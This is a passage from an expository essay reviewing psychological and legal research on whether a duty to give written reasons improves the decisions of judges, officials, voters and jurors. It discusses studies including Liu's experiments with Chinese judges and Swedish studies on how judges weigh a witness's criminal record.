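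As a filter on hunches, having to give reasons improves a judge's decisions only if it removes more wrong hunches than right ones. Suppose her hunches are right in 70 cases out of 100, and she rules for the other side whenever she cannot justify one. If she cannot justify 18 of her 30 wrong hunches and 7 of her 70 right ones, she decides 81 cases correctly. If she cannot justify 21 of the right ones instead of 7, she decides 67 correctly, fewer than if she had trusted her hunches. A judge with better hunches has more right ones to lose, so the filter has to be more accurate.

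Having to give reasons also can't weed out bad hunches if a judge can write a respectable opinion for any hunch. Posner (2013), in *Judicial Opinions and Appellate Advocacy in Federal Courts*, wrote after thirty years as a federal appeal judge that in a substantial fraction of the civil appeals his court heard argued, a mainstream judge could write a respectable opinion for either side. Most appeals, he thought, do have an answer that a judge can reach by applying known law to the facts, but in many of those an experienced judge will see the answer at once. Having to give reasons therefore helps mainly in the remaining cases, where the law gives an answer but the judge's first impression is wrong.

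Oldfather objects that Wasserstrom and Golding defined a court's decision too narrowly, as only the name of the winner. A court might rule that a driver is not liable because he was careful, or because the injured person was careless too. The driver wins either way, but the reason is what matters to future drivers. Oldfather argues that a judge typically starts with a broad result and narrows it as she writes, settling the reason for the result and then the reasons for that reason, so the decision is not complete until the justification is. If he is right, writing can improve a decision even when the winner stays the same.

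### Writing exposes gaps

Judges say that an opinion "won't write" when they cannot justify a hunch on paper. Alvin Rubin, a federal appeals judge, described in 1981 how he and his colleagues would read the briefs, study the record and decide to affirm or reverse, and then find that they could not write a professionally acceptable opinion that reached that result.

In a 1995 article that Oldfather quotes, Posner explained that reasoning that seems sound in the head can look half-baked on the page. A writer who reads his own sentences gets some distance from them and starts to wonder how other people would react. Posner added that many writers have only a general idea of what they will say until they begin, so a judge who leaves the writing to others misses any ideas that writing would have prompted.

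Oldfather reviews psychological research on composition that helps explain how writing can improve a judge's reasoning. A thought feels complete to the person who has it because she knows what she means. To write it down, she must choose words that a stranger can follow without hearing her tone of voice, and set out the steps in order. Once the argument is on the page, she no longer has to remember it and can inspect it. Carl Bereiter and Marlene Scardamalia call this "knowledge transforming" when it leads the writer to rethink her ideas. For example, she sees that readers will not understand a key term, tries to define it, discovers that she has no clear idea of it herself, and has to rethink the point. A judge who writes that the landlord "controlled" the stair may find, when she tries to define control, that the tenant controlled it too.

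They contrast this with "knowledge telling", in which a writer sets down what she already believes in the order it comes to mind. Writing this way doesn't change what she thinks, so the benefit depends on how the judge writes and whether she writes at all. If a law clerk drafts the opinion, the clerk does the rethinking, although a good clerk can still tell the judge that the result is impossible to justify. For writing to improve the decision, the judge must also be free to change her vote and able to put into words the things that ought to decide the case.

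Where those conditions hold, writing should help most with questions that must be worked through in steps, and it should change the reasons for decisions more often than the outcomes. A few experiments are consistent with this. People who talked aloud while solving the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs under fixed rules, did better than people who worked in silence. Winston Sieck and Frank Yates studied framing, the tendency to answer the same question differently when its wording changes. Drivers, for instance, will keep extra insurance that comes in the standard package but won't add it at the same price when it is optional. In all three of their experiments, people who wrote out their thinking were less susceptible to framing.

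The judges' own testimony is harder to weigh. They remember the decisions they could not justify in writing, but they have no way of noticing a wrong decision that was easy to justify, or a right one they abandoned because they couldn't find the words for it.

### Can putting a judgment into words make it worse?

Oldfather argues that writing makes decisions worse when they depend on weighing many facts that are hard to describe. Earlier commentators had assumed that writing either improves a decision or has no effect on it.

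His main evidence is an effect called verbal overshadowing. In a 1990 study by Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler, people watched a video of a bank robbery. Some then described the robber's face while others did an unrelated task, and everyone tried to pick him out of a line-up. Those who had described him did markedly worse. The usual explanation is that people describing a face focus on features that are easy to put into words, such as a big nose, and neglect how the features fit together.

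Other studies found similar results. In one, people who reported their thoughts while working on puzzles that yield to a single insight solved fewer of them than people who worked silently, though reporting made no difference to logic problems. In one of the insight puzzles, a prisoner climbs down using a rope half as long as he needs, by unravelling it lengthwise and tying the two halves together. In another study, people rated strawberry jams, and those who analysed their reactions agreed less with experts than those who simply tasted the jams.

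The experiments on analogy ought to worry lawyers more than the ones on faces. Sean Lane and Schooler asked people to judge whether stories were analogous, and those who thought aloud noticed surface similarities but missed deeper ones. Sieck and his colleagues got the same result in two studies with written justifications. Deciding whether a precedent applies is partly a matter of judging analogies. Two falls on a staircase look alike, but if the landlord knew that one stair was rotten, that case may have more in common, legally, with one about a boiler he knew was leaking.

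Oldfather's second body of evidence is unconscious thought theory, which the psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis and his colleagues developed in the 2000s. They held that people can consciously keep only about seven items in mind, so a person who deliberates over a complicated choice gives too much weight to a few salient features. In their view, unconscious thought has far more capacity but cannot follow strict rules. Someone choosing among several houses should therefore study the details carefully, turn to something else for a while, and then choose.

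Oldfather thought many rulings during a trial were more like recognising a face than solving a logic problem. A judge may have to decide whether evidence would prejudice the jury more than it would inform them, or whether fairness calls for an urgent order. If she has to explain such a ruling, she may be unable to state everything that influenced her, and trying to do so may lead her to give too much weight to what she can state. Explaining it will probably also make her surer of the result. He suggested that in these cases a judge should list the factors she considered without trying to say how much weight each one had.

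Since he wrote, large replications have produced very different results for his two bodies of evidence. In *Registered Replication Report*, Alogna and colleagues (2014) coordinated more than thirty laboratories that repeated the robbery study. People who described the robber straight after the video were only 4 percentage points less likely to identify him than people who had not described him. When they described him twenty minutes later, shortly before the line-up, the gap was 16 points. The gap in the original study was about 25 points. The effect is real but smaller than people had thought, and it depends heavily on timing. The robber was in every line-up, which leaves open whether describing him damaged people's ability to recognise him or only made them less willing to pick anyone.

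Nieuwenstein and colleagues (2015), in *On Making the Right Choice*, found evidence against unconscious thought theory. They tested 399 people under the conditions that the theory's supporters considered most favourable, and those who had been distracted before choosing did no better. Their analysis of earlier experiments found that the positive results came from studies with small samples.

Oldfather's argument survives in a narrower form. We now have no good reason to think that a judge will decide a complicated case better by not thinking about it. But there is some reason to think that describing an impression can spoil it, at least for faces, and credibility findings rest partly on impressions. Oldfather called the research on written justification exceptionally thin, and he expected writing to do less harm than speech because a writer can reread her reasons and see what they leave out.

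All these experiments used tasks in which some answers were plainly better than others. But when a court has to decide what a rule should be, people disagree about what would count as a better answer, and Oldfather doubted that writing makes such decisions worse. Writing might improve them by the judge's own standards. A judge who thinks only the text of a statute counts will probably analyse the text more carefully if she has to write the analysis down.

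A judge can't always tell beforehand which kind of case she has, because one that looks easy may turn out to be hard when she writes out her reasons. A general duty to write exposes such mistakes, but it also means that writing distorts some rulings.

### A reason commits its author in other cases

Frederick Schauer makes a different argument, which would hold even if writing did nothing for clear thinking, in his 1995 article *Giving Reasons* and again in *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009). It starts from the observation that a reason is nearly always broader than the result it supports. If you say you are carrying an umbrella because rain is forecast, you imply that you would carry one whenever rain is forecast. A doctor who prescribes a statin because a patient has high cholesterol has given a reason to prescribe it to the next patient with high cholesterol, though something else about that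 patient may outweigh it.

The US Supreme Court's decision in *Griswold v. Connecticut* (1965) shows that a reason can apply well beyond the case it was given in. The Court struck down a Connecticut law against contraceptives on the ground that all such laws intrude on privacy. Once it had given that reason, lawyers could rely on privacy in cases that did not involve contraception, as they soon did in the abortion case *Roe v. Wade*.

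Schauer argues that giving a reason therefore resembles making a promise. Other people rely on it, and a court that abandons it without explanation lets them down. The commitment is presumptive, so a later court can distinguish the earlier case or find stronger reasons on the other side, but it has to argue for doing so.

Commitment improves the decision itself only if the judge asks, before she signs the opinion, what her reason would require in other cases. If the answer is unacceptable, she narrows the reason or gives up the result.

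In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), neighbours sued to keep a Black family out of a house, relying on a covenant that barred sales to people of their race. The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection restrains the state, not private individuals, so the Supreme Court needed to find some action by the state. It found this in the state court's enforcement of the covenant.

By the reasoning in *Shelley*, the state discriminates when it lends its power to a private person's discrimination. That would include a court enforcing a will that leaves money to a son on condition that he marry within the family's religion, and police removing Black customers as trespassers when a café owner who refuses to serve them calls for help. The Court was not willing to go that far, and in the 1960s it decided several cases about sit-in protesters convicted of trespass without using that reasoning. Schauer treats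 this as an example of a reason that the Court did not take very seriously.

A judge who had considered those cases in 1948 could have reached the same result on a narrower ground, such as that the neighbours were using the courts to block a sale between a willing seller and a willing buyer. That ground would have applied poorly to the café and hardly at all to the will, and the Court would have had to say whether it accepted that. Working through the cases shows the judge what she is agreeing to, though it does not settle the moral question.

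A stated reason constrains later decisions only if the same court, or one that respects it, will face similar cases, if someone will remember the reason and quote it, and if the court will suffer for being inconsistent. Under those conditions, people who must give reasons should treat like cases more alike than people who need not. They should also rely less on facts they would be ashamed to state as a general reason, such as a party's race, although they might still act on those facts and give a different reason. Schauer points out that judges will have a motive to give narrow reasons or none, because every broad reason reduces their freedom in cases they cannot foresee.

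Generality has another drawback, which Schauer himself raised in a 2006 article, *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* A judge who draws a general rule from one dispute has it vividly in front of her, so she is likely to think it more typical than it is and to want a rule that does justice to its two parties. If she has just heard about a child hurt by a dog, her rule about dogs may be a poor one for the many that hurt nobody. Disputes that reach court are also unusual, since people tend to settle when the law is clear.

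Sherwin, in *Judges as Rulemakers*, accepts most of this but thinks the ordinary habits of common-law judges provide some protection. A judge who reads earlier cases in search of a rule or an analogy can compare them with her own, which gives her a better idea of what a proposed rule would do. Sherwin argues for this but offers no data. If she is right, a duty to state general reasons works better when combined with a duty to consult precedent.

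### Expected readers

A judge who writes an opinion knows that the losing side, her colleagues and perhaps an appeal court will read it. Psychologists study this as accountability, the expectation of having to justify a decision to others. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the experiments and concluded that only some kinds of accountability make people think harder.

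People think more self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify themselves to an audience whose views they do not know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, wants accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares more about how they reached their judgment than about what they decided. When people know the audience's views, they tend to shift towards them. When they have already committed themselves to a position, they tend to spend the extra effort on defending it.

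A 1983 experiment by Philip Tetlock shows how much it matters when people learn that they must give reasons. Participants read the evidence in a murder case, in different orders, and judged whether the defendant was guilty. Those who did not have to justify their verdict gave too much weight to whatever they had read first, but those who knew from the start that they would have to justify it did not. A third group were told this only after reading the evidence, and they were as biased as the first group, presumably because they had already interpreted the later evidence in light of the earlier.

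Judges meet some of these conditions. They know from the start that they will owe reasons, and an appeal court is well informed and entitled to ask for them. But a trial judge often knows what the appeal court thinks, so she may write what it wants to hear. On an appeal court, the judges commonly take a tentative vote before one of them starts to write. By then the author has told her colleagues where she stands, and accountability may make her better at defending her position but no better at judging whether it is right. Judges do sometimes change their minds after such a vote, as the phrase "won't write" shows. Lerner and Tetlock's conclusion suggests that they would change their minds more often if they wrote something before voting.

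Expecting to give reasons can also make people think more without thinking better. In a 1989 experiment by Tetlock and Richard Boettger, people made predictions from a mixture of useful and useless information. Those who expected to justify their predictions used more of the information, including the useless part, which moved their predictions further from what the useful part supported. A judge who wants to look thorough may likewise give weight to every fact in the file, relevant or not.

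### Meeting the opposing argument

The accountability experiments vary who will read the reasons. Other experiments vary what the reasons must contain, which bears directly on responsiveness. Fuller argued that judges should answer the parties out of fairness to them, and these experiments suggest that doing so may also correct the judge's mistakes.

In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had people answer two-choice general-knowledge questions and say how sure they were of each answer. People are usually too sure. In one experiment, some also wrote a reason why their answer might be right, and others a reason why it might be wrong. Writing a reason against their answer brought people's confidence closer to their accuracy. Writing a reason for it had no effect, probably because they had already thought of such reasons when they chose.

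Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the Opposite*, studied how people judge evidence on a disputed question, whether the death penalty deters murder. Supporters and opponents read about two studies with opposite findings. In earlier work, each side had found more flaws in the study it disliked and had become more convinced of its view. Asking participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible did not reduce this bias. Other participants had to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had found the opposite, and their bias largely disappeared.

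That experiment measured whether people applied the same standard to evidence on both sides, which researchers can check without knowing whether the death penalty deters crime.

Asking people to consider the opposite can fail if they have to come up with too many alternatives. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, studied hindsight bias, the feeling of having known all along how things would turn out. People who had to list ten ways an event might have ended differently became more convinced that the actual outcome had been inevitable. Ten ways are hard to think of, and people seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that there were few real alternatives. Listing two did not have this effect.

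Courts have an advantage here because a judge does not have to invent the opposing case. A party with a great deal at stake has paid a lawyer to make it as strong as possible, and the judge receives it before she decides. She still has to take it seriously then, and not merely write a reply after she has made up her mind. A rule requiring her to answer only the arguments that would defeat her conclusion also keeps the number she must address small.

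If this account is correct, the length of an opinion should matter much less than whose arguments it answers. Restating the winner's arguments for thirty pages should improve a decision about as little as giving the reason in favour that Koriat and his colleagues asked for. The tribunal in Mason's case would have had its best chance of noticing that it had misread the statute if it had been required to answer the two arguments it passed over.

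## Do judges and officials decide better when they must give reasons?

By the 2010s judges had been praising the discipline of writing for decades, but the legal scholar Zhuang Liu reviewed the literature and concluded that no experiment had tested its effect on judges. One obstacle is that contested cases have no agreed right answer to score a judge against. Liu avoided this problem by adding an irrelevant fact to the case file and measuring how much it affected the decisions.

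### The stolen bribe

*Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (Liu 2018) reports experiments on serving Chinese judges. The figures below come from the earlier account in Liu's dissertation, *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior* (2016). In September 2016, 145 judges on a training course in Hangzhou read short cases. In one, three men rob a woman in her car and flee on a motorcycle. She drives after them to get her wallet back and hits the motorcycle, and one of the men later dies. The judges had to decide whether she had acted in lawful self-defence or had gone too far and committed manslaughter, and what sentence she should get.

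Some of the judges also read that the woman was a government official, and that the 80,360 yuan in the wallet was a bribe she had solicited that day, for which she would be tried separately. The bribe has no bearing on whether she defended herself lawfully, but Liu expected the judges to dislike her for it. One group of judges went straight to the decision, a second had to write down their reasons first, and a third had to wait one minute before the decision page opened.

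| What the judges did first | Average sentence, no bribe mentioned | Average sentence, bribe mentioned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.74 years | 2.04 years | 1.30 years |
| Wrote reasons | 0.62 years | 0.96 years | 0.34 years |
| Waited one minute | 0.65 years | 0.98 years | 0.33 years |

Judges who decided at once gave the corrupt official nearly three times the sentence. Either writing reasons or pausing before deciding removed about three quarters of the gap. Of the judges who answered a question about their feelings toward litigants, 73% said these never influenced their decisions or did so only in extreme circumstances.

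Each group had only about 20 to 27 judges, so the results are less secure than they look in the table. The gap among judges who decided directly is statistically significant. But the claim that writing helps depends on the change in that gap, and the change is significant only at the 10% level, meaning that chance alone would produce one this large up to one time in ten. The change with the pause is not quite significant even at that level.

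The results for verdicts are even less clear, and none of the differences is statistically significant. Among judges who decided directly, 71% convicted the official with the bribe and 56% convicted the woman without it, a gap of 15 points. The gap disappeared among those who wrote reasons (57% and 60%), but after the pause it was 14 points.

Liu also checked whether writing makes judges ignore anything upsetting. In another case, a poor worker whose wages are three months late steals 23,172 yuan from his co-workers. Some judges read that he had recently been released from prison for theft, which is a ground for a longer sentence under Chinese law. Judges who decided at once and judges who wrote reasons both added about a year for it, while those who paused added slightly less. Writing therefore seems to have reduced the effect of a fact that should not count without reducing the effect of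 one that should. This is better evidence of improvement than shorter sentences alone would have been.

If a minute's pause helps judges as much as writing does, the benefit may come from stopping to think rather than from putting an argument into words, and a duty to give reasons is one way to make a judge stop. But the experiment is too small to show that the two are equally good, and the reasons in it were brief. The judges who wrote spent an average of 322 seconds on the case, against 284 for those who paused and 206 for those who did neither, so the writers spent about two minutes more than the last group. Judges who fully work through an argument on paper might gain something that a pause can't give them.

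On the other hand, most trial judges have far more than a minute to think. Liu compared writing with deciding in under four minutes, which is more like hearing a crowded list of bail applications than trying a contested case. A judge who has thought about a case for three weeks has presumably already had whatever benefit a pause provides, so writing may add less than it did in Hangzhou.

In the bribe case, judges who decided directly were on average 72% sure of their decision, compared with 64% for those who wrote reasons and 66% for those who paused. Liu suggests that judges in this case noticed a conflict between their first reaction and the law. The lower confidence among those who wrote reasons is the opposite of what Oldfather had expected, which was that explaining a ruling would probably make a judge surer of it. In the theft case, writing did not lower confidence and may have raised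 it slightly.

In the 2018 article, Liu also tested what happens when judges delegate the writing, as American judges often do to their law clerks, and found that delegation reinforced the bias. A plausible explanation is that the judge commits herself to a result when she tells someone else to defend it, before anyone has tried to justify it, and then receives a competent argument for what she already felt.

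### Before or after the verdict

Liu's judges wrote their reasons before they decided, unlike judges on the many appeal courts that vote first. An earlier series of experiments in Liu's dissertation, with a total of 184 judges, directly tested the effect of this order. In the case they were given, a poor man is taking his pregnant wife, whose waters have broken, to hospital on his motorcycle when he hits a pedestrian. The pedestrian spends 56 days in hospital and loses more income than the rider can easily afford to repay. The law requires the rider to pay in full, but a sympathetic judge will want to reduce the sum.

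Every judge in this experiment gave reasons, but some wrote them before the verdict and others after. Of the 37 who wrote reasons first, 24 ordered full compensation, compared with 14 of the 44 who gave the verdict first. Their average award was also about a third higher (183,490 yuan against 138,402), and they were less confident (56% against 69%). The effect on verdicts is large and unlikely to be due to chance. It fits Tetlock's finding that having to justify a verdict doesn't help people who learn of the requirement too late. Requiring courts to explain what they have already decided may therefore do little to improve their decisions.

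Two other experiments in the series suggest that writing reasons may work partly by reminding judges that they are doing law, and that reading legal prose may have some of the same effect. In both, judges decided without having to explain anything first. In one, judges who read the legal arguments in a stiffer, more technical style acquitted more often (24 of 43, against 12 of 39), which Liu counted as the less impulsive result in that case. In the other, judges who first answered a hard question about a legal definition unrelated to the dispute also leaned towards the verdict Liu considered less impulsive, though that result was borderline.

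The last experiment in the series told some judges that law students would discuss their decisions, with the judges' names removed. This had no detectable effect. Of the 25 judges who were told this, 16 awarded full compensation, as did 18 of the 29 who were not. The result is weak evidence against the idea that judges are more careful when they expect readers. But a judge has no reason to fear anonymous discussion in a classroom, whereas an appeal court can set her judgment aside.

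### Following the rule when the rule seems unfair

In the motorcycle case, Liu treated the award that followed the law as the more deliberate decision, but many people would say the judges who eased the burden on a poor man rushing to a delivery room were right. The experiment measured formalism, which means deciding by the letter of a rule even where the result seems unjust. It found that writing reasons first made the judges' decisions more formalist.

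Katz and Zamir studied this in four pre-registered experiments, meaning they recorded their plans before collecting the data. They noted that earlier work had asked whether giving reasons reduces bias, but not whether it makes people less willing to depart from a rule when following it would be unfair in the individual case. In *Judicial Decision Making*, an overview of his research, Katz describes the main result: judges who give written justifications tend to follow legal norms more closely and rely less on their own sense of equity. The overview gives no figure for the size of the effect.

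This might happen because following a rule is easier to justify than making an exception. Suppose a tenant has ten days to file a claim and files on the eleventh because she was in hospital. A judge who need not explain can let the claim through. If she must write reasons, she can justify refusing it in one sentence by citing the rule. To allow it, she must explain why the deadline does not apply to this tenant, and whether it would apply to one whose child was ill or whose car broke down. By Schauer's point about generality, her reason for excusing this tenant also commits her to excusing other latecomers it covers. A judge who cannot find an acceptable general reason may fall back on the rule.

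Katz and Zamir's result is consistent with reasons working by commitment. It is equally consistent with a duty to write favouring whatever is easiest to defend on paper, since rules are easy to cite and fairness is often hard to put into words. Oldfather worried about this kind of distortion. We cannot distinguish it from improvement in these experiments, because a judge ends up following the rule whether she drops an exception because it is indefensible or drops a good one because she cannot articulate it.

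Getting judges to follow rules more closely is also not easy. *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, a handbook chapter published in 2025, reviews the few experiments that directly test how far the law itself influences judges, and finds the effect puzzlingly weak. If clear rules influence judges less than lawyers suppose, a requirement that strengthens that influence could matter a good deal. Requiring reasons is not the only possible way to do this. In another study that Katz describes, judges read the law in favour of litigants they sympathised with, and an instruction to stick to the plain meaning of the text significantly reduced the effect. The instruction told judges how to decide but did not require them to explain their decisions.

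Katz and Zamir's experiments also concerned precedent. They tested whether a court's departure from the rule in a hard case affects the ruling in a later easy case, where rule and fairness agree, and whether following the rule in an easy case affects the ruling in a later hard one. For both sequences, they examined how giving reasons affects the earlier decision's influence.

On Horty's model, the answers ought to depend on the factors. If a court excuses a late tenant because she was in hospital, it has ranked illness above the deadline, and a tenant who forgot gains nothing from the ruling. But people may reason less precisely, remembering only that the court excused someone and then excusing the next person too. Katz argues elsewhere that judicial discretion tends to expand over time and is then hard to restrain. Written reasons could slow the expansion by recording that illness was the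 ground, or speed it up by giving later lawyers a phrase they can interpret more broadly. The same conflict between rule and fairness arises when software decides, and Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, have since studied how language models resolve it.

### Swedish judges and the witness with a record

If giving reasons helps because it makes judges consider the other side, making them write reasons on both sides should help. Liu cites an experiment in which car experts estimating a price were less influenced by a suggested figure after discussing reasons against it. Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues (2018) tried the technique on Swedish courts in *Reasons Pro et Contra as a Debiasing Technique in Legal Contexts*.

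The researchers wrote to all 667 professional judges at Sweden's municipal courts and to 738 lay judges, who are members of the public without legal training, about a case of assault outside a cinema in Malmö. One of the witnesses, Tony T, had recently served two years in prison for weapons offences. The researchers asked how far this conviction counted against his credibility, on a four-step scale from not at all to strongly. Some recipients first had to write down reasons why it would affect his credibility and reasons why it would not.

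Professional judges who gave reasons hardly differed from those who did not. Of those who gave no reasons, 76% considered the conviction irrelevant, compared with 79% of those who gave reasons. At the other end of the scale, 7 of the 143 judges who gave no reasons thought it counted clearly or strongly against him, and none of the 96 who gave reasons thought so. Lay judges took the conviction more seriously overall and did not improve, with 63% calling it irrelevant without reasons and 61% with them. Zenker and colleagues estimate an 87% probability that writing reasons lowered the weight professional judges gave to the conviction, which they call weak evidence, and a 38% probability that it did so for lay judges.

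One problem is that there was little bias to remove, since three quarters of the professional judges already dismissed the conviction. Another is that the 96 judges who wrote reasons may have been more careful to begin with. Judges could decline to take part, fewer completed the longer questionnaire, and the researchers excluded anyone who was asked for reasons and wrote none.

The study's conclusion also depends on how it defines bias. Zenker and colleagues did not decide in advance how much a weapons conviction should affect a judge's view of a witness's honesty. They counted a significant difference between the two groups as bias, and a lower rating after giving reasons as an improvement. But some people think that a man who has trafficked in arms is less likely to tell the truth. If they are right, the judges who abandoned that view when giving reasons made worse judgments as a result.

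So the experiment only slightly supports the opposing-argument route. It also tests a weak version of that route, since Tony T's judges had no lawyers arguing either side and wrote things like "unrelated event".

### Officials who can avoid the duty

People in experiments have only a few minutes and no stake in the outcome, whereas Stiglitz (2025), in *Empty Reasons?*, studied officials at work. US federal contracting officers can award some contracts to a chosen firm without competition. The law required them to give reasons for some of these awards, but only when the contract was worth more than a statutory threshold.

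Stiglitz used difference-in-differences, which compares how two groups change over time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that after such a rule takes effect, the share of contracts put out to competition rises from 40% to 60% above the threshold and from 40% to 45% below it, where the rule does not apply. Something other than the rule probably caused the five-point rise below the threshold. Subtracting it from the 20-point rise above the threshold leaves 15 points as the estimated effect of having to give reasons. Stiglitz found that the real requirement made officials substantially more likely to open a contract to competition.

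In this study, "better" means that officials did more of what the statute was meant to achieve. This is a more practical measure than the ones in the experiments, and the officials were spending public money. But the result shows little about how they thought. An official who has to justify favouring one firm may realise that she has no good justification, which is the filter judges describe when they say an opinion won't write. Or she may have known that all along and fear that a reader will notice, which is accountability. Or she may find it less trouble to run a competition than to write the document. This last explanation involves no reasoning, and if it is right, a tedious form with no reasons on it might have worked as well.

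Stiglitz also found that contracts were unevenly distributed around the threshold because sophisticated entities influenced which side theirs fell on. Presumably some preferred a slightly smaller contract that required no explanation. He treats this as further evidence that the requirement mattered, which is reasonable, since people have little reason to avoid a rule that has no effect. It also shows that people may avoid a duty when they can influence whether it applies. American appeal courts can avoid the duty to give reasons much more easily than a contracting officer can, because they have discretion over when to write opinions.

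The requirement also had drawbacks. Secondary results suggest that officials awarded fewer contracts and that different firms received them. The rate of competition alone doesn't show whether the government was better off, because that depends on what it failed to buy and whether competition led to lower prices or better work.

### Citizens and jurors

Most of the remaining evidence comes from people who are not judges or officials. *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making* argues that lay people mostly behave very differently from judges on specifically legal tasks, and that only fairly realistic experiments, particularly those with real judges, can plausibly tell us about real judging. The Swedish results are a small example of this difference, since giving reasons may have had a slight effect on the professionals but had none on the lay judges. Still, lay experiments are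 larger, and they can show which kinds of error giving reasons can affect.

Chen and Libgober (2023), in *Do Administrative Procedures Fix Cognitive Biases?*, compared two requirements that American agencies face when they make regulations. A 1946 law requires them to state their reasons, and for major rules they must also quantify the costs and benefits. A nationally representative sample of citizens judged policies after doing one of these, both or neither. The study measured three errors: judging the same policy differently when its effects are presented as gains or as losses, favouring a policy because one's own party proposed it, and paying too little attention to scale, as when saving two thousand lives seems hardly more valuable than saving two hundred.

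Having to give reasons made people more sensitive to scale but had almost no effect on partisanship. Having to calculate costs and benefits reduced people's support for their own party's policies, even among those who got the calculation wrong. Calculating reduced the effect of framing outcomes as gains or losses mainly when people also gave reasons. No combination of the two requirements eliminated partisanship or the framing effect.

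Chen and Libgober suggest that a procedure corrects an error only if it interrupts the thinking that causes it. Giving reasons seems to interrupt quick emotional reactions about as well as calculation does. It works less well when bias distorts how people evaluate evidence, because a loyal party member can easily give the party's reasons. Calculation at least forces her to write down a cost. If this is right, Liu's bribe was a favourable test of giving reasons, since it worked by provoking dislike.

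The results of Blumenau's *Does Reason-Giving Affect Political Attitudes?* (2025) are even less encouraging. Blumenau surveyed more than 4,000 UK citizens twice on six political issues, and required half of them to write out their reasons before giving their opinion on each. He wanted to compare the account that reasons cause opinions with the account that people feel first and find reasons afterwards, as Hutcheson did with his hunches.

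On the first account, writing reasons should make a person's stated opinions more consistent. Suppose her opinion is the average of J considerations drawn from all those in her head, which have variance σ². The variance of her stated opinion is then σ²/J. If she thinks of two considerations, her answers will be fairly erratic, because they depend on which two come to mind. If writing reasons makes her think of eight, the variance falls to a quarter of what it was, and her answers in the two surveys should agree more closely. Her views on different issues should also correlate better, and if she thinks of arguments for the other side, she should become less extreme.

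Blumenau found that, on average, writing reasons changed neither how stable people's opinions were nor how far they disagreed with one another, and the sample was large enough to rule out effects large enough to matter. Opinions on different issues were very slightly more consistent in one sample, but not in a second. Blumenau also found no subgroup that benefited, and argues that a weak treatment is unlikely to explain the lack of effect.

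This is hard to reconcile with the idea that writing by itself improves judgment. It fits the view that reasons are mostly rationalizations, at least when people write in private about questions on which they have already taken a side. Liu's judges faced an unfamiliar dispute and had to overcome a dislike formed in perhaps half a minute, whereas a voter may have formed her opinion on taxes over twenty years. Blumenau's respondents also had no opponent to answer, no reader who could overrule them and no earlier decisions to follow. He concludes that any benefits of public deliberation must come from something other than private reason-giving.

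Some countries require jurors to give reasons. In Spain, jurors vote on a list of factual questions and briefly state which evidence persuaded them on each. *Diverging Decisions?* (2025) reports two experiments with American mock jurors in a defamation case. In the first, 267 people read a summary and gave a verdict in one of four ways. Some gave a general verdict, which only names the winner. Others gave a special verdict, in which jurors answer factual questions and a judge works out the result. The rest gave a general verdict under one of two versions of a requirement to state reasons. In the second experiment, 292 people heard a mock trial, deliberated in groups and gave either a general verdict or a special verdict with reasons.

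In both experiments, people using the general verdict were more likely to find for the plaintiff, the person who claimed to have been defamed. In the first, the special verdict asked for no reasons, so breaking the case into questions can shift verdicts on its own. In the second, the special verdict combined questions with reasons, so we can't tell which of them mattered. It also isn't clear that fewer wins for the plaintiff are an improvement. The aim was to find the procedure whose verdicts best match the evidence, and the paper cites older work suggesting that separate questions could make verdicts match it less well. In that work, mock jurors decided more in line with the evidence when it was presented in the order of a story than when it was sorted by legal issue. A 1990 experiment found that special verdicts left decisions about liability unchanged but raised damages.

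*Diverging Decisions?* also explains why reasons may do little when jurors give them after a verdict. Once people lean towards one side, they interpret new evidence to fit, which makes that side look even stronger. The reasons they later give come from the same leaning, so having to give them may make jurors surer of the verdict without improving it.

### What counts as better

The measures in these studies are all reasonable, but an answer can meet any of them and still be wrong. A judge can ignore the bribe and still misunderstand self-defence. An official can hold a fair competition for something the government should not be buying, and a voter can hold the same mistaken view in two successive surveys. Even rule-following measures the quality of a decision only if we assume that the rule should prevail, which is the point in dispute in a hard case.

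The strength of Liu's design is that it does not require an agreed answer about self-defence. But it detects only the influence of the bribe, which everybody agrees is irrelevant. A judge's mistaken theory of self-defence would affect her verdict equally with or without the bribe, so comparing the two groups would not reveal it.

The bribe case shows this limit. Liu adapted it from several real cases in which Chinese judges had reached different results, so whether the woman went beyond self-defence is a contested legal question. Writing reasons made the judges less likely to punish her for the bribe, but they still disagreed about whether chasing the robbers was a crime. Of those who wrote reasons, roughly 58% convicted her and 42% acquitted her.

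## Do written opinions report what moved the judge?

Liu could detect the influence of the bribe because he compared judges who read about it with judges who did not. Someone who has only a written opinion cannot make that comparison, because she sees one decision in one case. A judge who lengthened a defendant's sentence out of dislike is unlikely to say so, and may not know it. Researchers can get closer to an answer by giving many judges the same case, randomly varying one detail, and checking whether the judges' reasons mention it.

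### The general who helped an army

*Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) reports an experiment in which 32 US federal judges had 55 minutes to decide a lightly altered appeal from an international tribunal. Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues later ran the experiment in six more countries, and their paper *Are there Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging* (2020) gives the fullest account of the materials.

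The tribunal tried people for war crimes committed during the break-up of Yugoslavia. The real defendant, Momčilo Perišić, had been Yugoslavia's highest-ranking general and organised weapons and personnel for the Bosnian Serb army, knowing that it was committing war crimes. The only legal question was whether someone who aids a war crime must direct his help specifically at the crime, or whether any substantial help is enough.

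The researchers replaced Perišić with one of two invented men who had done the same things. Borislav Vuković, a Serb, became chairman of a nationalist party after the war and publicly mocked the tribunal. Ante Horvat, a Croat, joined a reconciliation commission and expressed deep regret. A court may consider such differences in sentencing, but they are irrelevant to whether the man committed the crime.

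Each judge also received one of two precedents. In the first, the tribunal had defined aiding a crime as help "specifically directed" at it, which favoured the general, but it had done so only in passing. In the second, the tribunal had held that specific direction was not required, but that case involved an officer in the same organisation as the killers, so a judge could distinguish it from the general's.

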